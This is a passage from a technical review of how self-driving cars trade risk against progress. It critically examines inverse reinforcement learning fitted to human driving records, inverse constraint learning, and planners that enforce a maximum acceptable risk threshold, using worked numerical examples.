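Individual weights also produced trajectories closer to the recorded ones than shared weights did, with an error of 2.07 metres compared with 2.68. The test probably overstates this advantage. Huang and colleagues cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of data into 50 five-second pieces, then randomly picked 35 to estimate the weights and 15 to test them. Fifty such pieces add up to 250 seconds, so they must overlap heavily, and most test pieces share several seconds with the pieces used for estimation. The advantage also shrank from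 0.61 to 0.41 metres when the model forecast the surrounding traffic instead of relying on the recording.

The third study, *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), covers city streets and presents a planner for the Waymo data. The planner generates 10 to 30 candidate plans, and a neural network predicts how other road users would respond to each one. If the car plans to yield at a junction, for example, the network predicts that the other car will go first. The planner then scores the candidates on speed, comfort, headway, sideways distance and predicted collisions. IRL estimated the weights for these scores from 10,564 recorded moments. The estimated weights matched the recorded driving better than weights an expert had tuned by hand.

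| Study | Measure of error (metres) | Maximum entropy IRL | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, free driving | Average along the trajectory | 0.21 | Approximation around recorded trajectory 0.23; best trajectory only 0.29; neural networks 3.73 |
| Wu and colleagues, merging | Average along the trajectory | 0.066 | Approximation 0.14; best trajectory only 0.14; neural networks 1.53 |
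| Huang and colleagues, NGSIM | Position after 5 seconds, best of three | Individual 2.07; shared 2.68 | Traffic formulas 4.50; constant velocity 4.99 |
| Huang and colleagues, Waymo | Position after 5 seconds, best of three | 2.78 | Neural network scoring candidates 2.91; neural network choosing speed and lane 5.66; traffic formulas 7.59 |

The errors in the first two rows can't be compared with those in the last two. In the last two, the IRL models also had an advantage over the traffic formulas, because their error was measured using the closest of their three most likely trajectories, while the formulas produced only one. The fairest comparison in the Waymo study is between IRL and the neural network that scored the same candidates, and their errors differ by only 13 centimetres. The network matched the driver's choice of speed slightly more often (96.6% against 95.4%). The main benefit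 of IRL here is that people can read its weights.

It is less clear what those weights describe. The Waymo study used only the tracks labelled as the self-driving car, because they contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. The driver may therefore have been a trained employee or Waymo's own software. The study also left out moments when the car averaged less than 3 metres per second, such as waiting at a red light, so the weights provide little information about how long to wait before edging out at a junction.

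### Later work

Newer studies use the same mathematics with different inputs. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which generates varied human-like traffic for simulators, uses the same likelihood and gradient but also grades driving by risk, based on headway and the inverse of time-to-collision. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates a single angle for each driver that describes how much the driver cares about other people's progress relative to their own. It updates the estimate as it receives more data on the driver's behaviour.

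Estimated weights can be uninformative. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) models junctions without traffic lights, and all its shared weights started at 1 and stayed close to 1. The researchers say this happened because they had already scaled the costs so well that equal weights were nearly optimal. Another possible reason is that the data hardly distinguished one set of weights from another.

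*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) applies maximum entropy IRL to small personal vehicles that travel in pairs, and compares the fitted weights with equal weights and with chance. The average log-likelihood is −3.35 for the fitted weights, −3.79 for equal weights and −4.77 for chance. These correspond to typical probabilities of 3.5%, 2.3% and 0.8% for what the driver did. About two thirds of the improvement over chance, measured in log-likelihood, comes from choosing sensible features and doesn't require estimating the weights.

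Other planners learn to score trajectories without weights that people could interpret. The planner in *Centaur* (2025) has a fixed set of 8,192 trajectories, and a neural network learns to prefer those closest to the recorded one.

### Estimating a limit instead of a weight

Inverse constraint learning estimates a threshold by looking for trajectories that would have been rewarding but drivers never take. In its maximum entropy version, a forbidden trajectory has a probability of zero, and an allowed one has a probability proportional to exp(reward).

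Suppose three trajectories have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and drivers always take the second. Without any limit, the model gives that choice a probability of 24%. Forbidding the third trajectory raises this only to 27%, but forbidding the first raises it to 73%. The method therefore infers a limit that rules out the first, which has the highest reward but was never taken. Forbidding both the first and third would raise the probability to 100%, so researchers add a penalty for limits that forbid more than necessary.

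The calculation works only if the rewards are known. A driver who never follows closer than 40 metres may be obeying a limit or may put a high weight on risk. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, acknowledge that behaviour alone can't easily separate these explanations, and they supply the reward themselves. Inverse constraint learning can therefore estimate where a threshold lies if drivers have one, but it can't show that they have one.

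Gaurav and colleagues estimate soft constraints, which drivers need to satisfy only on average. Someone who gets too close to another car in one drive out of ten breaks a hard constraint but may satisfy a soft one. Their software alternates between learning to drive as well as it can under the current constraint and updating that constraint. Each update raises the penalty for situations that the trained driver gets into and people avoid, while keeping the average penalty for the human drives below a fixed bound.

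Gaurav and colleagues applied this to about 100 real trajectories from highD, with speed and the distance to the car ahead as inputs. The estimated limit was 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second and 125 to 150 metres at 40, or roughly three to four seconds at both speeds. That is about twice the customary German following distance, although they measured between the centres of the cars, which adds a car's length. The limit rises with speed, as it should, but nobody can check whether three to four seconds is right because nobody knows what limit these drivers were obeying, if any.

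In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) used software instead of human drivers so that they could check the answer. They built a simulator from highD traffic data and trained the software to drive within one of two limits, a speed of at most 40 metres per second or a distance of at least 20 metres. They then tested whether four methods could recover the limit from the software's driving. Cars trained with their own method broke the speed limit in 24% of drives and the distance limit in 31%. Cars trained with a rival method broke the limits less often, in 14% and 19% of drives, but often left the road.

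These limits are not estimates of what people consider safe. At 30 metres per second, 20 metres is a headway of 0.7 seconds. Liu and colleagues also tried 60 metres, which matches the recommended two seconds, but the software learned to drive off the road to keep the gap. They rejected a limit of 35 metres per second because many of the recorded cars were going faster than that when the simulation began. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and higher rewards on the same two limits. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also presents them as the realistic driving test for such methods. Neither kind of experiment shows that the methods can recover a limit that human drivers obey, since neither has both real drivers and a known limit.

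### What closeness to human driving measures

The IRL studies count a model as successful if its trajectories end up near the recorded ones. This is a reasonable test for predicting what a driver will do next, but a crude test of safety. It treats all errors of the same length alike, even though a position two metres too far to the left may mean a head-on collision, while one two metres too far along an empty road is harmless.

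The comparison also ends after a few seconds. In the Waymo study, the researchers measured how far the planner's proposed trajectory was from the recorded one, but the planner never had to continue from where its own trajectory led, so small errors could not build up. In the study of personal vehicles, such errors accumulated. Fitting the weights to single moments missed problems such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place, so several weights in the final planner differ from the fitted ones.

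Simulators that let the planner drive can give a different ranking. The traffic formulas came last in the Waymo comparison, including the intelligent driver model, which sets a car's speed from its distance to the car ahead. But Jaeger and colleagues report that planners built on that model beat all the planners that only imitated people on the nuPlan benchmark. The two tests use different data and different versions of the formulas, but they show that the planner that best matches recorded driving doesn't necessarily score best in a simulator.

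Averages over many scenes can also hide the cases that matter most. *PLAN-S* (2026) compares a hand-written cost function with one learned by a neural network, using a driving score that includes progress and time-to-collision. Most of the test scenes are easy, and the hand-written function scored slightly higher overall, 89.36 to 89.07, but the learned one scored 17.2 points higher in hard scenes.

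Even a model that ignores risk can pass a test of how closely it matches human drivers. In the side-road example, a car with the fitted weights keeps speed in both types of encounter and matches 70% of the drivers. A car with a risk weight of zero makes the same choices, so it also matches 70%. The two cars would differ only when keeping speed saves less than 0.59 seconds, and the data contain no such encounter.

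## When do the estimated weights fail to show what drivers value?

Weights used to predict traffic don't need to match what drivers care about, as long as the predictions are right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this use of IRL from finding out what people want. Setting a car's trade-off requires the latter, because the car will meet situations that the recordings don't contain, and its sensors and reactions will differ from a human driver's. Economists estimate preferences for a similar reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case in Denmark, where the tax on new cars had been high for so long that past sales couldn't show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what car buyers wanted and used that to calculate how they would respond to a lower tax.

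### Many reward functions fit the same driving

Suppose drivers who catch up with a slow truck ten minutes before their exit overtake it 80% of the time. In the IRL model, the log-odds of overtaking (1.39) equal the value of ten minutes of clear road minus a penalty for the manoeuvre. The penalty could be 1 and the value 2.39, or the penalty could be 5 and the value 6.39. Both pairs fit the data equally well, but they lead to different predictions for drivers five minutes from their exit, for whom the clear road is worth half as much. With the first pair, 55% of these drivers would overtake, compared with only 14% with the second.

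Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this ambiguity in 2000. They dealt with it by choosing the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, but that function may not reflect what the driver values.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible. If people choose by the usual exponential rule, every reward function that fits has the form

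$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here π is the observed probability of action a in situation s, λ sets how random the choices are, T is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and γ sets how much the driver cares about the future. The value v of being in each situation can be any number. With 100 situations and 9 actions, the reward function consists of 900 numbers. The behaviour determines 800 of them and leaves 100 free.

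The best way to address this problem is to observe the same preferences under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two different values of γ, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant, which has no effect on behaviour. In the truck example, drivers five minutes from their exit supply the missing equation. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an analyst who can design the environments needs only a small number of them. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for whether a set of observations is enough, including when rewards are weighted sums of features, as in most driving studies.

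Analysts of driving records can't design the environments, though, and have to assume that drivers near the exit want the same things as drivers further away. Cao and colleagues also point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume that people consider only immediate rewards. The driving studies score trajectories a few seconds long, so the value of anything drivers hope to gain later, such as the clear road beyond the truck, is counted in the weights on speed or headway.

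### Values and mistakes

In the side-road example, 80% of drivers kept their speed to save 2 seconds and 60% did so to save 1 second. The weights fitted to these choices imply that drivers would give up 0.59 seconds to avoid one unit of risk. If one driver in five never noticed the waiting car and drove on, only 80 of every 100 drivers were paying attention. Of those 80, 60 kept their speed to save 2 seconds (75%) and 40 did so to save 1 second (50%). Weights fitted to the attentive drivers alone imply that they would give up 1 second per unit of risk, so the original fit understates by 41% the time they would give up for safety.

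Testing predictions would hardly reveal the error. If keeping speed saves 0.8 seconds, the original weights predict that 55% of drivers will keep their speed. The explanation with inattentive drivers predicts 56%, even though most attentive drivers would slow down.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's errors. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. A driver who tailgates may want to save time and plan sensibly, may want nothing and tailgate out of habit, or may hate tailgating and always do the opposite of what they want. More observations can't rule any of these out, because the proof already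 assumes that the analyst knows what the person does in every situation.

Complexity gives little reason to reject the last two explanations, if it is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each one. The perverse driver is about as simple as the sensible one, because the program only has to reverse two signs. The driver who wants nothing is simpler than any realistic account of human error. This argument depends on which programming language is used, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their result semi-formal.

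To separate what drivers value from their mistakes, an analyst can make assumptions about how people err. These are called normative assumptions because no observation can supply them. For example, an analyst can use a camera on the driver's face to identify and discard data from moments when the driver looked away. This assumes that looking away is a lapse rather than a choice to accept more risk to read a message.

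When such assumptions are wrong, the estimated weights can be wrong too. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model is robust to. The exponential rule still ranks behaviours correctly if the analyst misjudges only how consistent people are. It still identifies the best action if people choose that action more often than any other, which they don't when keeping speed saves 0.8 seconds. A model that assumes people always choose the best action isn't robust to any error. Skalse and Abate later concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the reward function. These are worst cases, and a particular driving study may do much better, but analysts can't confirm that from the study's own data.

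The estimated weights can also depend on how the fitting method handles choices that the model can't explain. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) fitted rewards for a racing game to preferences between drives. One method gave progress a weight of 0.5 and another gave it 7.0, because they differed in how they treated some of the preferences that the model got wrong.

### Overlooked and misjudged risks

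A driver may pay attention and choose sensibly but be wrong about the danger. If drivers at the side road believe the risk is half its true size, the estimate of 0.58 per unit of true risk corresponds to a weight of 1.15 per unit of perceived risk. If they learned the truth, they would want to save 1.17 seconds for each unit of risk they took, not 0.59, and only 46% of them would keep their speed to save one second. The recordings show only the product of the weight and the belief, so a careful driver who underestimates danger looks the same as a well-informed driver who cares less about it.

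Drivers can also overlook a danger. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver on a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice, on which the car slipped sideways 40% of the time. The driver wanted to avoid collisions but tended to ignore ice. They applied standard IRL to 100 of the driver's trips and allowed the inferred reward to include a liking for ice. A simulated driver with the best-fitting reward drove more erratically than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided the second of two ice patches, which the original driver crossed about as often as the first. In this case, no reward of the kind they tried could reproduce the original driver's behaviour.

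Banerjee and colleagues propose estimating what drivers overlook instead. In ten traffic scenes from the Waymo data, their method recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. But they gave the method what the drivers wanted, so it had to estimate only the biases. In the grid world, it was also worse at detecting a tendency to ignore parked cars than one to ignore cones, although the penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times as large.

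Risk-sensitive IRL estimates the weights and the driver's view of the probabilities together. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, assume that a driver considers a set of probability distributions Q and prepares for the worst of them:

$$\text{perceived cost} = \max_{q \in Q} \; \sum_i q_i \times \text{cost}_i$$

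If Q contains only the true probabilities, this is the ordinary expected cost. If Q contains every possible distribution, the driver considers only the worst outcome.

Ten volunteers in a driving simulator had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car accelerated, braked or did nothing (30% probability each) or changed lanes (10%). The volunteers knew the manoeuvres but not the probabilities. Singh and colleagues fitted the new model to one minute of driving and tested it on another. One volunteer stayed about six car lengths back and drove as if the probability of braking were between 50% and 85%. The new model predicted this person's following distance 22% better than a model that used the true probabilities. For a volunteer who stayed about three car lengths back, it was only 2.6% better.

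The choice of model also changed the estimated weights. The table shows each volunteer's weight on falling behind divided by their weight on getting too close. The two features have different scales, so only the differences between the columns are meaningful.

| Volunteer | Model with the true probabilities | Risk-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Expects braking | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| Hardly expects braking, unsure about acceleration | 1.2 | 8.5 |

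The second volunteer's ratio rises sevenfold although the driving is the same. Even the better model can't separate belief from caution, because someone who knows that the car brakes 30% of the time but wants to be ready when it does behaves like someone who thinks it brakes 70% of the time. Singh and colleagues knew the true probabilities because they had programmed the car, but analysts of real traffic don't know them.

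Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on how people choose between gambles, gives a specific form to such distortions. People act as if a probability p were

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With γ = 1 there is no distortion (this γ is unrelated to the one for the future). With a smaller γ, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, fitted this curve to 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout in the INTERACTION recordings. A driver about to enter could wait, or go and hope the other car would yield. The researchers first estimated the weights on speed, comfort and safety with IRL, then estimated γ from the decisions to go or wait.

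The estimate of γ was 0.67, meaning drivers treat a 1% probability as about 4% and a 90% probability as about 76%. The model predicted 95% of decisions correctly, compared with 82% for a rule based on time-to-collision. But Sun and colleagues did not compare it with the same model without distortion, so the gain may come from the other features. They also calculated the probability of yielding with their own formula, based on the two cars' times to the crossing point. If that formula is too confident, a γ below 1 corrects the formula and is not evidence that drivers distort probabilities.

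Neither study involves probabilities as small as those of real crashes. The fitted curve, if extended to a probability of one in a million, would inflate it by a factor of about 90, and no roundabout data can test this extrapolation.

The best solution is to measure drivers' beliefs separately, by asking them or by varying known probabilities in a simulator. Analysts sometimes assume instead that drivers know what will happen. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* uses the partner vehicle's recorded path so that errors in a prediction model won't affect the weights. But if a driver wrongly expected the partner to slow down, the driver's error will affect them.

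### What else the weight on risk contains

Hurry, habit and the law also influence how people drive, and they often vary together with risk. Suppose that all drivers have a risk weight of 1, but their time weight is 1 at midday and 2 in the rush hour. Keeping speed always saves 2 seconds. It adds one unit of risk at midday and two in the denser traffic of the rush hour. The log-odds of keeping speed are then 2 − 1 = 1 at midday and 4 − 2 = 2 in the rush hour. An analyst who assumes constant weights has to solve

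$$2w_{\text{time}} - w_{\text{risk}} = 1 \qquad\qquad 2w_{\text{time}} - 2w_{\text{risk}} = 2$$

The solution is a time weight of 0 and a risk weight of −1, which fits perfectly. Under these weights, the drivers seem not to care about time and to enjoy danger.

In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, choices look random because people respond to things the analyst can't see. The standard version assumes that these influences average zero in every recorded situation. Hurry breaks this assumption because drivers are in more of a hurry at rush hour.

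The fear of fines distorts the estimate in the other direction. If each unit of risk from speeding also brings an expected fine, and drivers would give up 0.3 seconds to avoid that fine, then only 0.29 of the 0.59 seconds is for safety. A car using the estimated weight would be about twice as cautious as these drivers when passing a cyclist, where nobody expects a fine. Knox and colleagues warn that a hand-written reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out. When the weights are estimated, an omission can also change the other weights.

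Drivers sometimes follow a rule instead of trading safety against progress. A driver who waits 30 seconds at a red light on an empty road, and avoids perhaps a hundredth of a unit of risk, appears willing to wait 3,000 seconds to avoid a full unit. Most likely, the driver is just obeying the light. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticise the use of IRL to guarantee ethical AI systems and argue that such systems must represent norms explicitly.

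Analysts can add hurry, fines and rules as features, but this helps only if they vary separately from risk. A change in enforcement that leaves the danger the same would show how much of the weight comes from fear of fines. An experimenter can vary hurry by assigning arrival times.

### A copied gap is not a copied risk

Even correct weights describe people, who see and react differently from a machine. Suppose a person follows 40 metres behind another car, both travelling at 30 metres per second, and the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s². If the person reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, they hit the car ahead at about 8 metres per second. A self-driving car that follows at the same distance, brakes equally hard and reacts after 0.5 seconds stops with 25 metres to spare.

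Limited sensor range can make a self-driving car less safe than a person at the same speed, even if the car reacts faster. At 25 metres per second, the same person needs about 90 metres to stop, so they can avoid a stationary obstacle they see 100 metres away. A self-driving car whose sensors recognise the obstacle only at 50 metres hits it at 13 metres per second, so copying the person's speed would be a serious mistake.

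A self-driving car could copy the weight that drivers place on risk, instead of their gap or speed, and calculate the risk from its own abilities. This works only if the risk feature measures actual danger. In the NGSIM study of individual drivers, the feature for the car ahead depended on headway alone, so copying its weight would give the self-driving car much the same headway however fast it reacts. The recordings contain too few crashes to estimate how dangerous a given headway is.

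The theory offers no general guarantee either. Skalse and Abate show that, under the standard models, an estimated reward function may lead to the wrong behaviour when the effects of actions change, even if the model of the driver is correct. Their result covers reward functions of any form, so knowing more about the form can help. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also gives conditions under which observations of several people are enough to train software for a new environment, even if they don't determine a unique reward function.

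Even if the transfer succeeds, the car may drive differently from people. If it has a human weight on risk but reacts faster than a person, it would follow more closely, because each metre of gap adds less to its safety. The driver behind would still need 1.5 seconds to react when the car brakes.

### What more data would cure

More recordings of the same kind reduce chance errors but not bias. In the example with inattentive drivers, a million encounters would give a very precise estimate of the weight on risk, but that estimate would still be 0.59 seconds, not the attentive drivers' 1 second.

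More varied recordings can fill gaps in the data and resolve the ambiguity between reward functions. The drivers in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* were almost always at cruising speed, so the fit couldn't estimate a penalty for standing still. Recordings of starts and stops would make that possible. Varied recordings can also help distinguish the original weights from an explanation that includes inattentive drivers. If keeping speed saved no time, the original weights predict that 36% of drivers would still do it, while the explanation with inattentive drivers predicts 40%. A thousand such encounters would probably be enough to choose between them. But if the share of inattentive drivers can vary between situations, that explanation fits either result.

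Researchers need different data to account for each influence, such as arrival times for hurry, changes in enforcement for fear of fines, and drivers' own estimates of the danger for mistaken beliefs. Even with these data, somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as a mistake. Recordings of human drivers also don't show how quickly a particular self-driving car reacts or how far its sensors can detect objects, so its engineers have to measure both on the car.

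## How does a car drive under a single risk threshold?

Engineers can also set the trade-off without inferring it from how people drive. They choose a maximum acceptable risk, and the car estimates the risk of each trajectory and rules out those above the maximum. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents such a planner. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes it in more detail and tests several thresholds.

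### From collision probability to permitted trajectories

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates candidate trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different sideways positions with different final speeds, and estimates the risk to every road user on each one.
2. It sorts the candidates into four validity levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk R_max, and valid.
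3. It takes the candidates in the best level that contains any, and calculates their costs.
4. It follows the candidate with the lowest cost until the next round.

To calculate a risk, the planner needs the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause. A neural network predicts each road user's position as a bell-shaped distribution, and the collision probability is roughly the share of that distribution inside the area the car will occupy. The harm H to road user A in a collision with B depends on how abruptly A's velocity changes:

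$$\Delta v_A = u \times \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B} \qquad\qquad H = \left[1+\exp\left(c_0-c_1\,\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}}\right)\right]^{-1}$$

Here m is mass and u is the speed of A relative to B, which depends on their speeds and directions. H is the probability of a serious injury. Its coefficients come from US crash records, with separate values for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The model excludes age, gender and property damage by design.

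Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by 4.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.3.

For each road user, the planner uses the highest risk at any moment in the two seconds. It doesn't add up the risks from each moment because the collision probabilities are not independent.

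The planner still ranks valid trajectories by a weighted sum of risk, mobility and comfort, so the car keeps trading risk against time below the threshold R_max. The risk part combines several ethical principles, whose weights Geisslinger took from a survey. If no candidate is valid, the planner ignores mobility and comfort and minimises the risk part alone. If R_max were zero, no candidate would be valid with anyone else nearby, because a bell curve never quite reaches zero. The car would still drive, but as if time and comfort didn't matter.

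### Waiting behind a cyclist

Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a car that has caught up with a cyclist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that overtaking has a collision probability of 4 in 10 million and a harm of 0.5, which gives a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷. If R_max is 10⁻⁷, the car may not overtake as long as it can stay behind at a lower risk.

Geisslinger simulated a similar case, with a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road and trucks coming the other way. Without a threshold, the car overtook because the time it gained outweighed the risk in the cost function. With the same weights and an R_max of 10⁻⁷, the car stayed behind the scooter, without any special rule about when to overtake.

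The length of the delay does not change the threshold. If the cyclist rides at 5 metres per second for five kilometres, on a road where the car could drive at 20, the passengers lose 12.5 minutes, but the car still may not overtake at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷. It has to wait until a gap in the oncoming traffic brings the risk below the threshold.

The planner also has to detect danger in time. Geisslinger found that with a horizon of one second instead of two, it couldn't properly assess the risk of overtaking and might start a manoeuvre that became dangerous later. Once the car is beside the scooter with a truck approaching, every candidate may exceed R_max. The rule then allows the car to take the least risky one, even if it could have avoided the situation by acting earlier.

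### Where the threshold comes from

The 2022 paper leaves the value of R_max for society to decide. A later paper from the Technical University of Munich, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), makes a first attempt to derive one. It borrows risk-benefit analysis from the approval of medicines:

1. Compare self-driving cars with other kinds of transport, to find how much risk people accept in return for mobility.
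2. Adjust this level for ethical and psychological effects on whether people will accept self-driving cars.
3. Use the accepted risk as a limit on trajectories, and test it in simulation.

Unlike an estimate from driving records, this derivation doesn't require guessing what a driver saw or whether the driver was in a hurry. But the result depends heavily on which form of transport is used for comparison. According to the International Railway Safety Council's *Safety Statistics*, car occupants in the EU face about 28 times, and bus passengers about three times, the risk of death that train passengers do. A limit based on cars would therefore be about nine times as high as one based on buses. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses commercial aviation to set a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per vehicle mile.

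It is also doubtful that people accept a risk just because they live with it. *The Concept of "Acceptable Risk" Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* (2021) points out that aviation and rail have predefined risk limits because passengers are passive, while road safety has traditionally treated road users as active participants who accept the current risk. It argues that most road users should count as passive too. The comparison with medicines has a similar weakness, since a patient who takes a drug gets both the risk and the benefit, but a pedestrian bears the risk of somebody else's faster journey and gets little of the benefit.

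The psychological adjustment can change the threshold even more than the choice of comparison can. Insurance Journal (2018) reports a survey in which people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. In the same survey, half of the respondents would accept only a death rate 350 times lower than the current worldwide rate. The second figure would make the threshold at least 70 times stricter than the first.

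The units are another obstacle. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that criteria for acceptable risk come in forms such as deaths per year, which are hard to compare with the risk of a particular system. R_max applies to a two-second plan. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers a sixtieth of a mile in that time, so the aviation target allows about 3.3 × 10⁻¹² fatal crashes per plan. An R_max of 10⁻⁵ is three million times higher, but it limits the risk at the worst moments rather than the average risk, and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

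Leaving injuries aside, suppose one plan in a thousand reaches the risk limit, R_max, and the rest carry no risk. An R_max of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ would then meet the target. If only one plan in a million reaches the limit, R_max could be 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers can't convert the target into an R_max without knowing how often the car will drive near its limit, which depends on roads and traffic.

The car must also estimate these tiny risks correctly. Suppose a predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and a collision happens if the other road user is at least 2.6 metres further over than expected. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of a collision is 10⁻⁷. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 metres, it is more than 70 times as high.

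Geisslinger's model includes only the uncertainty about other people's movements, not errors in detecting them or in locating the car. It also places some of the predicted positions off the road, where nobody would drive, which makes the collision probability too low. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing methods more generally for relying on fitted formulas or severe approximations.

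### The test on 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger ran the planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection for testing planners. Some reproduce recorded traffic, and others are dangerous scenes that researchers wrote by hand. The harm in the table is the sum of H over all collisions that occurred. The last column shows results for the planner without risk in its cost function.

| R_max | Total harm | Average risk | Average risk without risk in the cost function |
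|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.21 | 3.83 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 14.13 | 3.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.29 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.32 | 2.62 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.13 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 12.00 | 2.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12.73 | 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.63 × 10⁻⁵ |

A threshold of 10⁻⁵ cut the harm by 21%, but the strictest threshold did slightly worse. Geisslinger attributes this to the simulation, in which the other road users followed fixed movements and never reacted to the car. A real driver usually brakes when the car ahead slows down, but a simulated one would not, so slowing down could cause a rear-end collision.

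The car's average speed fits this explanation, because it rose slightly rather than falling as the threshold became stricter, from 8.68 metres per second at 10⁻³ to 8.75 at 10⁻⁶. Chance could also explain the difference between 12.00 and 12.73, which is less than the harm of a single collision at the top of the scale.

For the same reason, the test is little help in measuring how much a strict threshold reduces progress. In traffic that reacts to it, the car could reduce its risk by driving more slowly, so a lower R_max would make journeys longer.

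A lower threshold can also raise the average risk, as the last column of the table shows. Lowering R_max from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced the share of planning steps with a risk above 10⁻⁵ from 4% to 3%, but risks above 10⁻⁴ became more common, so the average rose. The rule did not limit how far the risk could go above the threshold when the car exceeded it.

### A threshold on which measure of risk?

A value for R_max has meaning only once engineers have defined the risk it limits. *The Safety Shell* (2023) also uses a single threshold, set by experiment, but it scores severity from 1 to 2, so the worst crash counts at most twice as much as the mildest. Geisslinger's harm scale runs from 0 to 1, so the same threshold would permit different driving in the two systems.

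Even with one scale of severity, there are several ways to turn possible outcomes into a single risk. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, compares four:

- The expected value is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Geisslinger's product of probability and harm is of this kind.
- The worst case is the most severe outcome, however improbable.
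- Value-at-risk at 99% is the lowest level that the severity has at least a 99% chance of not exceeding.
- Conditional value-at-risk at 99% is the average severity in the worst 1% of cases.

A rulebook is a list of rules ranked by priority. For example, avoiding pedestrians might rank above staying in the lane. Wongpiromsarn gives each rule its own risk measure and threshold, and counts only the risk above the threshold as a violation.

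In the worked example, a car drives at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Severity is the square of the speed at which the car would hit someone. If the car keeps its speed, the chance that someone steps out is 0.1% and the severity is 15² = 225. If the car brakes gently at 1 m/s², the severity falls to 15² − 2 × 1 × 25 = 175. But some pedestrians take the braking as a sign that the car is giving way, so the chance that someone steps out rises to 1%.

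| Measure of risk | Keep speed | Brake gently | Less risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 | Keep speed |
| Value-at-risk, 99% | 0 | 0 | Equal |
| Value-at-risk, 99.5% | 0 | 175 | Keep speed |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 99% | 22.5 | 175 | Keep speed |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 99.95% | 225 | 175 | Brake gently |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 | Brake gently |

The expected value is 225 × 0.001 = 0.225 if the car keeps its speed and 175 × 0.01 = 1.75 if it brakes gently. Conditional value-at-risk at 99% is the average over only the worst 1% of cases. If the car brakes gently, all of these cases are collisions, so the value is 175. If it keeps its speed, only a tenth of them are, so the value is 22.5.

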